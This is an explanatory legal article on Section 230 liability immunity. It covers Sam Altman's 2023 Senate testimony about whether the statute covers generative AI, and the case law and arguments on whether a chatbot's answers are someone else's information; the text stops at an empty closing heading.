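# Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony on Section 230 and liability for AI outputs

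## What Section 230 protects

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework" for generative AI, according to the official record, *Oversight of A.I*. Section 230 is the 1996 US statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. Websites, apps and internet providers invoke it when sued over a user's words. Most of the argument about it concerns one sentence and one definition in the statute.

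Section 230 appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its subsection (c)(1) forbids treating an online service, or anyone who uses one, as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that travels over the internet. Together, these passages protect a service against claims over third-party content, which somebody else provided, but not over first-party content, which the service created or helped to create. Subsection (c)(2) separately protects a service that removes material in good faith because it finds the material obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

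### The rulings behind the statute

Under American defamation law, a newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had written it, while a library or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the libel. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes how two courts in the 1990s tried to apply these rules to online services and reached opposite results. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial court considered a newsletter that an outside firm had loaded onto CompuServe, an early online service. CompuServe had no chance to review the text first, so the court compared it to a newsstand and found it not liable. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court considered message boards that received more than 60,000 posts a day. Prodigy used screening software and "Board Leaders" to remove posts that broke its guidelines.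 Because Prodigy removed some posts, the court treated it like a newspaper and held it responsible for a libel it had left up.

Under the two rulings, a service that never looked at its boards was safer from liability than one that tried to moderate them. Prodigy told the court that if it had to choose between being liable for every message and deleting none, it would delete none. Representative Chris Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward" on the House floor in August 1995, and he and Representative Ron Wyden offered the amendment that became Section 230. Congress enacted it in February 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. The lawmakers who reconciled the House and Senate bills wrote that one of the section's specific purposes was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*.

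Courts soon extended the protection beyond Prodigy's situation. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown user had posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing that listed Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran complained, AOL took the advertisement down, and a similar one replaced it. He argued that AOL had a duty to remove such posts and screen for new ones once it had notice, much as a newsstand would. The federal appeals court rejected the claim. It read Section 230 as barring suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. Most other appeals courts adopted that reading, though the Congressional Research Service sees signs that some recent decisions are retreating from it.

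### Three conditions

A defendant that wants the protection of subsection (c)(1) must meet three conditions:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, the statute's term for a website, app, internet provider or similar service.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information.
3. The information came from another information content provider.

If any one of them fails, the subsection does not bar the claim.

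Suppose a diner posts a review on a restaurant website, falsely stating that the kitchen served rotten meat, and the restaurant sues the website for defamation. The website gives many users access to a server, so it is an interactive computer service. Defendants usually meet this requirement, and courts have accepted Google, Amazon, Craigslist, broadband companies and web hosts. The restaurant's claim also treats the website as a publisher, because defamation involves publishing a statement. Suing the website for failing to check or remove the review would not help, since those are also a publisher's tasks. Finally, the diner wrote the whole review. The website therefore wins, though the restaurant can still sue the diner. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) gives the same result for a libel on Facebook, where the person who wrote it is responsible and Facebook's owner,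 Meta, is not.

If a website's own staff wrote a review, Section 230 would not protect the site, because the information would not have come from another provider. The law's application to AI is disputed because it is unclear whether a chatbot's output can meet this requirement.

Whether a claim treats a service as a publisher is harder to decide when the complaint is about design. *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a November decision from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, shows how finely judges now distinguish between such complaints. The plaintiff sued Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram. The judges barred her claims that Meta should have verified ages and identities at sign-up, that it should have warned users about traffickers, and that its algorithms connected traffickers with vulnerable people, all of which they saw as stemming from Meta's role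 as a publisher of users' posts. But they let her proceed on the claim that Instagram lacked an adequate tool for reporting trafficking, because Meta could improve the tool without necessarily having to monitor posts. The decision does not bind later panels, but it applies the same three conditions the court has used for years.

### Roommates.com and material contribution

The words "in whole or in part" matter most when a service and its users both helped create the content. The leading case concerns Roommates.com, a website that matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. To join, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, as well as their preferences about the same traits in a roommate. Local fair-housing groups sued, arguing that the site was acting as a housing broker and doing online what the Fair Housing Act forbids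 a broker to do in person.

In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for eight of eleven Ninth Circuit judges, considered the site's features separately. Section 230 did not protect the questionnaire, because the company wrote the questions itself. It also did not protect the answers on each profile page, even though subscribers had picked them, because the company supplied a short menu of choices and turned away anyone who refused to answer. Kozinski likened this to a real estate broker who refuses to take on clients unless they say whether they are Jewish. The search and email systems were also unprotected, because they used those compelled answers to hide listings. For example, a gay man got no alert about a room whose owner had ruled out gay men.

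The site kept its protection for one feature, a blank "Additional Comments" box at the end of registration. Some subscribers used it to demand a roommate of a particular race. The company published these comments as written. It gave no guidance on what they should contain, and it could not have found the unlawful ones without reading them all.

To reach these results, Kozinski had to decide what it means to "develop" information. In the broadest sense, nearly everything a website does develops content, including sorting and searching, and that reading would eliminate the immunity. Limiting development to material that originates entirely with the website would ignore the statute's words "in part". He chose a middle course, defining development as "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness". Under this material contribution test, a service can help with a post and stay protected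 unless it helps with the part that makes the post illegal. An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message stays protected, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting loses protection because the edit creates the libel. A search engine that handles a query for a "white roommate" is also protected, because it offers the same neutral tool for every query.

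Three judges dissented from the rulings on profiles and searches. Writing for them, Judge Margaret McKeown argued that sorting and searching are central to what an online service does, and that the majority had left companies with no "bright lines". The majority answered that close cases should be decided in the website's favor, because websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

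Courts still disagree about how much help is material. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, law professor Eric Goldman discusses a 2025 ruling from the federal appeals court in New York against EZ Lynk, which runs a kind of app store for car software. Some of its programs, written by outside developers, disable emissions controls. The court still refused protection at an early stage of the case because the government alleged that EZ Lynk had recruited those developers and worked with them before launch. Goldman objects that every app store works with developers to make their products compatible. In a smaller, easier case from the roundup, a Missouri state senator reposted a false claim about who had carried out a shooting and added a line about closing the border. Section 230 did not cover the added line because it was his own content, although the post he shared was someone else's.

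### Exceptions

Some kinds of case fall outside the statute even when a defendant meets all three conditions. The main exceptions are these:

- **Federal criminal law.** Prosecutors can charge an online service with a federal crime as they could charge anyone else.
- **Intellectual property.** A copyright owner's claim, for instance, proceeds under copyright law. Courts disagree about whether the exception extends to state intellectual property laws.
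- **Sex trafficking.** Congress added this exception in 2018. It admits certain state prosecutions, and it admits victims' civil suits under federal trafficking law if the conduct behind the claim amounts to the federal crime.

The trafficking exception has not preserved every victim's claim. In the Instagram case, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the plaintiff's claim under the federal trafficking statute, without discussing the exception. Another exception covers laws on the privacy of electronic communications. States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but the statute overrides inconsistent state law. This is how it defeats ordinary defamation and negligence claims, which arise mostly under state law.

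### Immunity and liability

Immunity defeats a claim even if the defendant would otherwise be liable, meaning legally responsible for the harm. A company that Section 230 does not cover lacks this defence, but a claimant must still establish liability with a cause of action, which is the legal ground for a suit, and the facts to support it.

The best example is Roommates.com itself, which had no immunity for its questions but still won. After the 2008 decision, the trial court found that the site had broken federal and state housing law, ordered it to stop, and awarded the fair-housing groups $494,714.40 in legal fees. On appeal, Kozinski (2012) held in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com, LLC* that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a roommate. The Act applies to the sale or rental of a "dwelling", which he read as an independent living unit, partly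 because a law dictating whom people live with would raise serious constitutional doubts. Since choosing a roommate by sex was therefore lawful, helping people to do it was lawful too.

A company that Section 230 does not protect is not necessarily liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable under the Anti-Terrorism Act, regardless of whether Section 230 protected it. The Ninth Circuit let the reporting-tool claim against Meta go forward but left the trial court to decide whether the law recognises such a claim.

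### California v. Meta

Companies value Section 230 largely because it can end a suit at the start, before the parties exchange evidence. Roommates.com, by contrast, needed about eight years to win on the merits. The Ninth Circuit's 10 August 2026 decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* limits what a company can do when a trial judge refuses to end a suit early.

State attorneys general, school districts and individuals had brought thousands of suits alleging, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others continue, and Meta appealed immediately. Federal appeals normally wait for the final judgment, with a narrow exception for rulings that a later appeal could not repair, such as one that wrongly forces a defendant to stand trial when the law guarantees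 that it need not. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for a three-judge panel, held that Section 230 gives no such guarantee. It is "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit", and an appeal after the trial can correct a wrongful denial of that defence. The court therefore dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction. It did not decide whether Section 230 covers the addiction claims, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

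Meta's best argument rested on the text of subsection (e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. The first half of that phrase would seem to add nothing unless it bars the suit itself. Nguyen replied that it might cover suits for court orders rather than damages, or might be redundant. She also cited statutes in which Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have directly addressed the question, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

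The decision drew sharp criticism. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick argued that the law's true benefit was getting baseless cases dismissed as early as possible, since the cost of defending them is enough to make a website delete lawful speech. Sophia Cope of EFF, a digital rights group, argued similarly in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), stressing that small services cannot pay for years of litigation as Meta can. She quoted the 2008 Roommates.com opinion, under which Section 230 should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as ultimate liability. Nguyen cited that opinion several times on other points but did not address the passage. Her general answer was that the court had used the word "immunity" loosely in the past and had never decided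 whether a company could appeal immediately.

The critics are right about the cost, but the ruling takes away less than Masnick's headline suggests. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset under Section 230, and the judge in Meta's litigation dismissed some claims that way. A company that loses at that stage can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early. Meta asked once, over an earlier group of claims, and the judge refused. Without that permission, a service in the Ninth Circuit that loses an early motion, even wrongly, must now litigate to a final judgment before an appeals court will hear its Section 230 defence.

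## What Altman told the senators

Several of the senators who questioned Altman already regarded Section 230 as a mistake. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said in his opening remarks that Congress should not repeat that mistake with AI, and that companies should be liable when their systems cause harm. He later recalled that he had argued for abolishing the section some 15 years earlier. In his spoken opening statement, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for the most powerful models but did not mention Section 230. He discussed the section and lawsuits in exchanges with Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley.

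Altman testified alongside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a frequent critic of current AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. All three took an oath. Hendrix (2023) posted *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing, on the website Tech Policy Press the same day and told readers to check quotations against the video. The Senate Judiciary Committee printed the official record in 2024.

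### The Swisher interview

Durbin based his question on a podcast interview Altman gave in March 2023. The journalist Kara Swisher had asked him about a Snapchat chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The chatbot had allegedly advised a 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis, and a 13-year-old on creating the right mood for sex with an adult. Swisher asked who would be liable if a teenager followed such instructions. She said Section 230 "doesn't seem to cover generative AI" and asked whether that was a problem.

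Altman replied that "we will need a new law", according to Swisher's (2023) edited transcript, *Sam Altman on What Makes Him 'Super Nervous' About AI*. He expected liability to need a few different frameworks. He thought that if someone had modified a model, the last person to touch it should be liable. When Swisher brought up platforms' full immunity, Altman said, "I don't think we should have full immunity." But he understood why people would want "limits on it", apparently meaning limits on liability, because companies needed room to experiment.

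He had therefore rejected full immunity but left open partial protection. He neither accepted nor disputed Swisher's remark on whether the existing statute covered generative AI, though his call for a new law is easier to understand if he agreed with her. The episode description for On with Kara Swisher's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4 & the A.I. Arms Race* (2023) was less careful, omitting the word "full" when it promised to explain why Altman did not believe AI developers should have Section 230 immunity.

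### Durbin asks for lessons

At the hearing, Durbin told Altman that he had "agreed" with Swisher that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI and that developers like OpenAI should not have full immunity. Altman had said the second himself, but the first was Swisher's claim about existing law, and Altman did not correct Durbin.

Durbin then asked what Congress had learned from Section 230 that applied to AI. Altman said he did not yet know "exactly what the right answer here is", and that a very new technology needed "a new framework". He said companies like his bore a lot of responsibility for their tools, but so did users and the businesses that build products on them. He had similarly told Blumenthal a little earlier that users needed to take responsibility for verifying the models' output.

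Durbin said he was unhappy with how online platforms had turned out after Congress gave them breathing space, and Altman said he was too. But Altman distinguished AI from those platforms. Senator Amy Klobuchar described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and getting one that sent voters to an invented address. Altman told her that "this is not social media". He described ChatGPT as a tool that one person uses to generate content, which that person can check, change or discard before it spreads.

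### Graham asks whether OpenAI claims the immunity

Graham came closest to asking about OpenAI's legal position. He first described a mother who complains three times that an app is being used to bully her child. The company's terms of use promise to prevent bullying, but she gets no response, the child commits suicide, and the family cannot sue. He asked whether the witnesses agreed that this should not happen again, and Altman said yes. Marcus interrupted to point out "a fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content", which later became central to the legal argument over chatbots. Graham did not pursue this and instead asked whether Marcus wanted liability where people are harmed. Marcus said, "Absolutely."

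Montgomery said IBM had publicly advocated a "reasonable care standard" for liability, under which a company is liable if it fails to take the precautions a reasonable company would take. This differs from both full immunity and automatic liability for every harm. When Graham later asked whether IBM claimed that Section 230 applied in this area at all, Montgomery answered that IBM was "not a platform company" and repeated its support for reasonable care, without either claiming the protection or giving it up.

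Graham said he wanted to understand the law as it existed, and asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI was not claiming that Section 230 applied to its tool. Altman confirmed this and said the company was claiming that everyone needed to work together on "a totally new approach". He added, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework."

Graham next asked whether he could sue OpenAI under existing law if its tool harmed him. Altman said this was beyond his legal expertise. He said OpenAI had been sued before, but not for that, and mostly over "pretty frivolous things". Graham then asked whether Altman understood that people whose lives AI had ruined could sue the company that made it. Altman said yes, but explained that "there needs to be clear responsibility by the companies", which describes what the law should provide. Finally, Graham asked him to confirm that he was not claiming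 any legal protection, such as Section 230, for his industry. Altman replied, "No, I don't think we're saying anything like that."

Graham and Altman then discussed a licensing agency, which Altman supported. Graham pointed out that people can sue the maker of a ladder that doesn't work, and that ladders also have to meet standards. Altman agreed.

### Hawley proposes a right to sue

Hawley returned to lawsuits near the end of the hearing. He doubted that a new agency would work because he thought regulated industries usually end up controlling their regulators. He suggested that Congress create a federal private right of action, which would let people harmed by generative AI sue individually or in class actions. People who received medical or election misinformation could use it.

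Altman asked, "Can't people sue us?" Hawley answered that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but he did not think any federal law guaranteed that people harmed by generative AI could sue. Altman said he thought many other laws already set standards under which people could sue the company, "unless I'm really misunderstanding how things work". He said clearer laws on AI and consumer protection would still be a good thing.

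In his reply, Hawley distinguished between the immunity and the right to sue, which Graham had treated as one issue. Creating a new right to sue would not necessarily remove an immunity. Altman was right that plaintiffs already had possible claims, since state law covers defamation, negligence and defective products. But he named no specific law, and he had told Graham that he could not answer the same question.

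Marcus thought existing laws, written long before AI, left too many gaps. He saw no good way to apply them to someone who produces billions of pieces of misinformation. He also expected Hawley's plan to make lawyers rich while working too slowly, because litigation "can take a decade or more". Hawley asked if he thought the courts would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways they would. Hawley's better reply was that companies change their behaviour when they fear being sued, whether or not a case finishes. He asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion. Marcus said he did not want to rule out litigation as one tool among several.

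Durbin and Hawley had both spoken as if Section 230 plainly did not cover generative AI. Marcus then said, more accurately, that as far as he knew, nobody knew whether it did. Many people had speculated about it during the hearing, he said, "but it's not solid". Specialists were still debating the question. Two months earlier, *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability* (Hendrix, 2023) had presented interviews with three experts, each with their own views on whether the section would apply to systems like ChatGPT. Hawley told Marcus that Congress could easily settle the matter by passing a law to exclude generative AI, and Marcus called that "an important start". Altman did not comment on the suggestion. Congress has since considered similar bills.

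Blumenthal then suggested that the duty of care Montgomery favoured would fit well with Hawley's private right of action. Montgomery agreed, and added that AI is "not a shield". She said a lender or employer that discriminates because it relied too heavily on an AI tool is already responsible, just as it would be if a person had made the decision.

### The written answer of June 2023

Durbin followed up in writing, quoting Altman's phrase "a new framework" and asking which features it should have. Altman replied on 22 June with his fullest account of the idea, in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023).

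Altman proposed that AI services, the companies that build on them and users should share responsibility, each answering for the choices it controls. This differs, at least for modified models, from what he had told Swisher, which was that the last person to touch the model would be liable. Under this proposal, liability would depend on what each party had deliberately done. It would count in a developer's favour if it had clearly stated which uses it allowed or had built reasonable safeguards, and against a user if they had ignored the rules or worked to get round the safeguards. His reason was that AI results "respond to human-driven commands" and are not determined by the system alone.

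Altman warned that overly strict rules might lead companies to censor or restrict what their systems offer, harming free speech and education. He also saw a danger in lax rules, which could let a company profit from weak oversight while the rest of society bore the harm. He wanted companies to disclose risks and test their systems before release, but warned that a badly designed liability rule could give them a reason to disclose less. He asked Congress to fit any new rules to existing laws in fields such as health, finance and education.

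The proposal is easiest to apply when a user has behaved badly. If someone defeats a model's safeguards to obtain instructions for a crime, most of the blame would fall on that user. It is much less clear what should happen when nobody has broken a rule. In his opening statement, Marcus had described a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. The person who asked the question may have done nothing wrong, and the developer may have tested its model and warned users about errors. The professor may never have used the chatbot or agreed to its terms, and Altman's written answer does not specify who, if anyone, would have to compensate him.

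It also leaves out how to divide damages among several parties and whether a developer's safeguards would defeat a claim or only reduce what the developer owes. It gives weight to stated usage rules, although Graham had complained about companies that publish such rules and then fail to enforce them. Altman mentioned enforcement against misuse as part of OpenAI's approach, but did not make it a condition of any protection.

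Altman's written answers were firmer than his testimony on whether people could sue OpenAI. He told Durbin that a "wide range of existing laws already apply to AI, including to our products". He did not mention Section 230, although Durbin had mentioned it in his question.

### Three ways to read the testimony

Altman's answers can be read as a statement of what the law is, a view of what it should be, or a promise that OpenAI would never claim Section 230 immunity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record supports some of these readings much more than others.

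Altman's description of Section 230 as the wrong "framework" leaves open whether it applies, since a person could think the law a terrible fit for chatbots and still expect a court to apply it to them. Moments later, he declined to say whether Graham could sue OpenAI, saying he lacked the legal expertise, so it would be odd to treat the "framework" remark as a legal opinion. The main evidence for reading it as one is that Graham had said he was asking about the law as it existed. Altman also did not object when Durbin and Hawley each told him that the section did not cover his company.

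Altman was much clearer about what the law should be. In March he wanted a new law, in May he wanted a new framework, and in June he described one. But he did not ask Congress to exclude AI from Section 230. He opposed full immunity, though under the approach in his written answer, a developer with clear rules and reasonable safeguards would still have had some protection. This is compatible with IBM's reasonable care standard, although Altman did not adopt that term.

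It is hard to find a promise about Section 230 in Altman's testimony. Graham asked what OpenAI was "claiming", and Altman also answered in the present tense, qualifying his answer with "I don't think". He was describing the company's position in May 2023, when by his own account nobody had yet sued it over the kind of harm Graham meant. Graham did not ask what OpenAI would do in a future case. No senator asked Altman for a commitment on Section 230, though they did ask for commitments on other subjects. Marsha Blackburn, for instance, asked him to commit to not training models on artists' copyrighted songs without their consent, and he did not give her a direct yes.

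Press accounts blurred these differences. Gizmodo's *Altman Asks Lawmakers If ChatGPT Users Can Sue Him* quoted "Can't people sue us?" and followed it with "I don't know yet, exactly what the right answer here is", as though both came from one reply to Hawley. Altman had said the latter to Durbin, much earlier, about the lessons of Section 230. He told Hawley that people probably could sue. He had sounded less certain with Graham, so there is some basis for the article's impression of doubt, but it placed that doubt in the wrong exchange. The article also described a disagreement over whether chatbots "should" receive the immunity that social media companies have, but nobody at the hearing argued that they should. The disagreement was over whether existing law already covers them, which only Marcus treated as an open question.

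Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) made a smaller mistake. It reported an apparent consensus that the statute "should not apply" to AI, then said Altman might believe it "doesn't apply", without noting that these are separate claims. But Axios was right to doubt that he was accepting total legal liability, since in his written answer five weeks later he described responsibility as shared and warned against strict rules.

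### Whether the testimony binds OpenAI

Altman's testimony did not change Section 230, and his opinion of the statute does not bind the judges who interpret it. Even a formal concession in a lawsuit generally binds a party only on the facts, and the reach of Section 230 is largely a question of law.

Altman testified under oath, but perjury law punishes witnesses only for material statements they do not believe. If OpenAI's lawyers later invoked Section 230, that would not show that Altman was insincere when he called it the wrong framework, because companies often rely on laws their executives would like to replace.

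A plaintiff might argue instead that OpenAI had waived the defence. Waiver requires a party to intentionally abandon a known right, and Altman's hedged reply to Graham is weak evidence of that. Another doctrine, judicial estoppel, can stop a party that won in court with one position from later taking the opposite one. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the Supreme Court said that judges usually ask whether the party had persuaded a court to accept its earlier position. The doctrine fits poorly here because Altman was speaking to a Senate subcommittee, not a court.

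The testimony could still be useful as evidence, because federal rules generally allow a plaintiff to introduce what a company's chief executive said about its business. Altman's factual statements may matter more than his opinion of the statute. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that OpenAI's system refuses requests for violent content and content that encourages self-harm. He said it also refuses all adult content, because OpenAI cannot reliably separate the harmful kind from the rest. In his written reply to Blumenthal about artists' work, Altman denied that outputs are "simply reproductions and rearrangements" of training material. A plaintiff could cite such statements to argue that OpenAI helps create what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI could respond, as Altman also said, that users direct the tool and decide what to do with the results.

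## Whether a chatbot's answer is someone else's information

Section 230 protects a company only when the information at issue came from another information content provider. A chatbot responds to a user's prompt, and its model learned from text that other people wrote, but usually nobody else wrote the answer itself. Judges therefore have to decide whether the user, the people who wrote the source texts or the company created the harmful part of an answer. No court had decided this question when Gary Marcus told the senators that nobody knew whether the law covered generative AI, and few have decided it since.

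### The case against immunity

The argument has three steps:

1. The model composes the words of its answer.
2. Composing words is the "creation or development" of information, at least "in part".
3. The company that runs the model is therefore an information content provider and has no protection for that answer.

Three months before Altman testified, Matt Perault argued in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023) that ChatGPT drafts text itself, whereas Twitter does not draft its users' tweets and most Google results only identify existing websites. Perault, a technology policy researcher who now heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a model that drafts text had no part in developing the content. He allowed for exceptions, such as a product that uses a language model only to rank search results or highlight passages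 in them.

Perault did not welcome the court rulings he predicted. He expected companies without immunity to restrict their products, and small developers to stay out of the market for fear of legal costs. He preferred a separate law giving developers narrow immunity, perhaps for two years, while researchers studied the harms.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both told the *Washington Post* in March 2023 that the law does not protect chatbots. Cox argued from the text that a service loses the protection if it helped create or develop the content, and that ChatGPT creates content. Wyden argued from the law's purpose, which he said was to protect sites that host and organise their users' speech, rather than a company's own products. Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it, so Cox's role in writing the law adds little to his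 textual argument.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark about AI in *Gonzalez v. Google* carries less authority than people often give it. The case concerned YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. At the argument in February 2023, Gorsuch observed that AI "generates poetry" and "polemics", which he said went beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and was not protected. Perault presented this as a statement that Section 230 would probably not cover language models. But Gorsuch's next words were "Let's assume that's right", and he then asked about recommendations. The Supreme Court disposed of the case two days after Altman's hearing without interpreting Section 230.

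Gorsuch took his list of verbs from the statute, whose definition of a protected service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." A developer could argue that its chatbot digests content, which would help show that the developer runs an interactive computer service. But a company can run such a service and still be the content provider of a particular statement, as Roommates.com was for its questionnaire.

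The second step of the argument is the weak one. A model might write every word of a paragraph but add nothing to a libel it found elsewhere, and the company would then have a good defence under the material contribution test. A claimant could reply that the test defines only "development", and that writing a new sentence is plainly "creation". If so, a company would lose its protection for accurately paraphrasing a libel but keep it for quoting the same libel, which seems odd when the test allows editing. The argument is much stronger when the model also supplies the falsehood.

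### The case for immunity

Jess Miers defended immunity in a March 2023 interview with Hendrix. She was then legal advocacy counsel at Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose partners include Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon, and she described the group as "Section 230 absolutists". She responded to the objection that Congress could not have had chatbots in mind in 1996 by saying that Congress expected the internet to keep changing and wrote the law to last. Her reply is fair, but it does not settle who creates a chatbot's answers, since the definition of a content provider also applies to new technology.

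Her main argument is that the person who enters the prompt is the information content provider, because ChatGPT does not produce anything on its own. She compared the prompt box to the blank comment box on Roommates.com, for which the site kept its immunity. But Roommates.com published what its users typed into that box. Somebody who types an accountant's name into ChatGPT and gets back an accusation of fraud has supplied only the name. Prompting an answer is like commissioning an article, and the person who commissions an article has not usually written it. Even if a user does contribute to the unlawful content, the words "in part" allow for the company to be a second provider.

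Miers also relied on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit case about a man who died after buying drugs through a website. The site had predicted what interested him and sent him notifications, and the court held that Section 230 protected it. Miers argued that ChatGPT likewise predicts what a user wants. But the site's predictions led the man to other users' posts, while a chatbot's prediction is the text the user reads. The court described the site's features as tools for other people's communication, which were "not content in and of themselves".

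Another argument is that other people wrote the training data, so ChatGPT might only be curating or summarising their work. This describes some answers well, but a model can also produce a claim that appears in none of its sources. A writer who once used the word "embezzled" about a banker has not provided a chatbot's statement that an accountant embezzled money. Miers conceded that describing these systems as remixing third-party content was "very reductive" as an account of the technology, though she thought it good enough for the legal question.

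The best precedents for her side involve search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google had displayed a fragment of a list of Texas court cases in which the end of an entry about indecency with a child ran into the name of Colin O'Kroley, whose unrelated lawsuit came next. A reader could easily have taken him for a sex offender. The federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only made automated edits to someone else's text. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a New Jersey trial court reached the same result for autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a query. It reasoned that the suggestions reflected links other people had made between a name and certain terms.

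These rulings show that software can shorten and rearrange text without making its owner a content provider. They would protect a chatbot that displays or condenses a source, but they do not cover new factual claims, because the words in Google's fragment were already on the Texas list, in the same order.

The law firm Crowell & Moring has extended the neutral-tool argument by citing the Supreme Court's *Taamneh* decision, in which the justices regarded Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to content. The firm compares such an algorithm to a "pipe" through which posts travel. But the Court was interpreting an anti-terrorism law in *Taamneh*, and the algorithm passed on posts written by Twitter's users. A February 2026 article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argued that Congress wrote Section 230 for passive intermediaries and that readers are likely to believe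 an invented accusation that appears under the name of Google or OpenAI.

Miers accepted one limit to her position. She thought she would have a viable claim that YouTube had materially contributed to unlawful content if it generated a title that changed the meaning of a user's video, for example by saying that she hated Section 230. Her opponents apply the same test, so they disagree with her mainly about how often a chatbot makes that kind of change.

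### Grimmelmann's two stories

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Hendrix that the question would not have a simple answer, because two accurate descriptions of language models lead to opposite results. If someone asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis, the answer reflects thousands of explanations in its training data. He compared it to a composite face made by blurring many photographs together. If someone asks about scandals involving a named person, the model may invent one, because an account of a scandal usually follows such a question. His example was a claim that he beats puppies, which no source had made. He thought a model that produced it would have contributed materially to the illegality.

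In December 2023, the Congressional Research Service also declined to give a single answer, writing in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the result might depend on the product and the claim.

Grimmelmann wanted courts to work this out case by case, even if they got some decisions wrong. He admitted that Section 230 makes this harder, since it ends many suits before a judge reaches the facts. He was not worried that liability would stop the technology, and he thought fear of liability might lead companies to test their models more carefully before releasing them.

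### An accountant accused of fraud

The material contribution test gives different results for chatbot answers that look similar. Suppose Paul Carter, an honest accountant, sues a chatbot's developer over an answer saying he stole from his clients.

The easiest case for the developer is one where the chatbot quotes the accusation from a web page and names the page. The page's author created the libel, so Section 230 should protect the developer as it would a search engine that displayed the same sentence. Carter can still sue the author.

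Now suppose the chatbot fairly summarises the page's accusation of theft against Carter in new words. The accusation still comes from the page's author, even though the model generated the wording. The snippet cases favour the developer here, and so does Grimmelmann's composite face. A judge who gave more weight to the new wording could disagree. The developer's position would be much weaker if the page said a client had accused Carter and later withdrawn the claim, but the summary left out the withdrawal. That omission would resemble the editor's deletion of the word "not" in the Roommates.com opinion.

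A chatbot may instead merge two people. One page truthfully reports that a different Paul Carter was convicted of fraud, another describes the accountant's practice, and the chatbot combines them into one biography. Neither author accused the accountant of anything. The chatbot created the connection between them, which is the unlawful part. The developer would cite *O'Kroley*, where a misleading combination also caused the harm. But Google's fragment only implied a connection, while the chatbot stated one outright and has no single source that a reader could check, so immunity would probably fail.

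If a user asks a neutral question about Carter and the chatbot invents an accusation of fraud that appears nowhere in its training data, it is hard to identify anyone else who could have provided it. This is the strongest case for denying immunity, though Carter would still have to prove defamation, including whatever fault the law requires.

The hardest case is a user who asks for the libel. If the prompt is "Write a post saying that Paul Carter stole from his clients" and the chatbot returns little more than that sentence, the user created the accusation and Miers's argument about the prompt succeeds. Chatbots usually add more. If this one adds a sum of money, a date and a quotation from a distressed client, the model has supplied the details that make the user's accusation believable. Goldman has suggested, in a paper quoted by Reason, that the law might end up treating the model and the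 user as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent. Miers told the magazine that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets round reasonable safeguards, and Altman made a similar proposal in his written answers to the Senate. Such evasion is a good reason to limit liability, but the current definition of a content provider has no exception for companies that took care.

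### Bouck v. Meta

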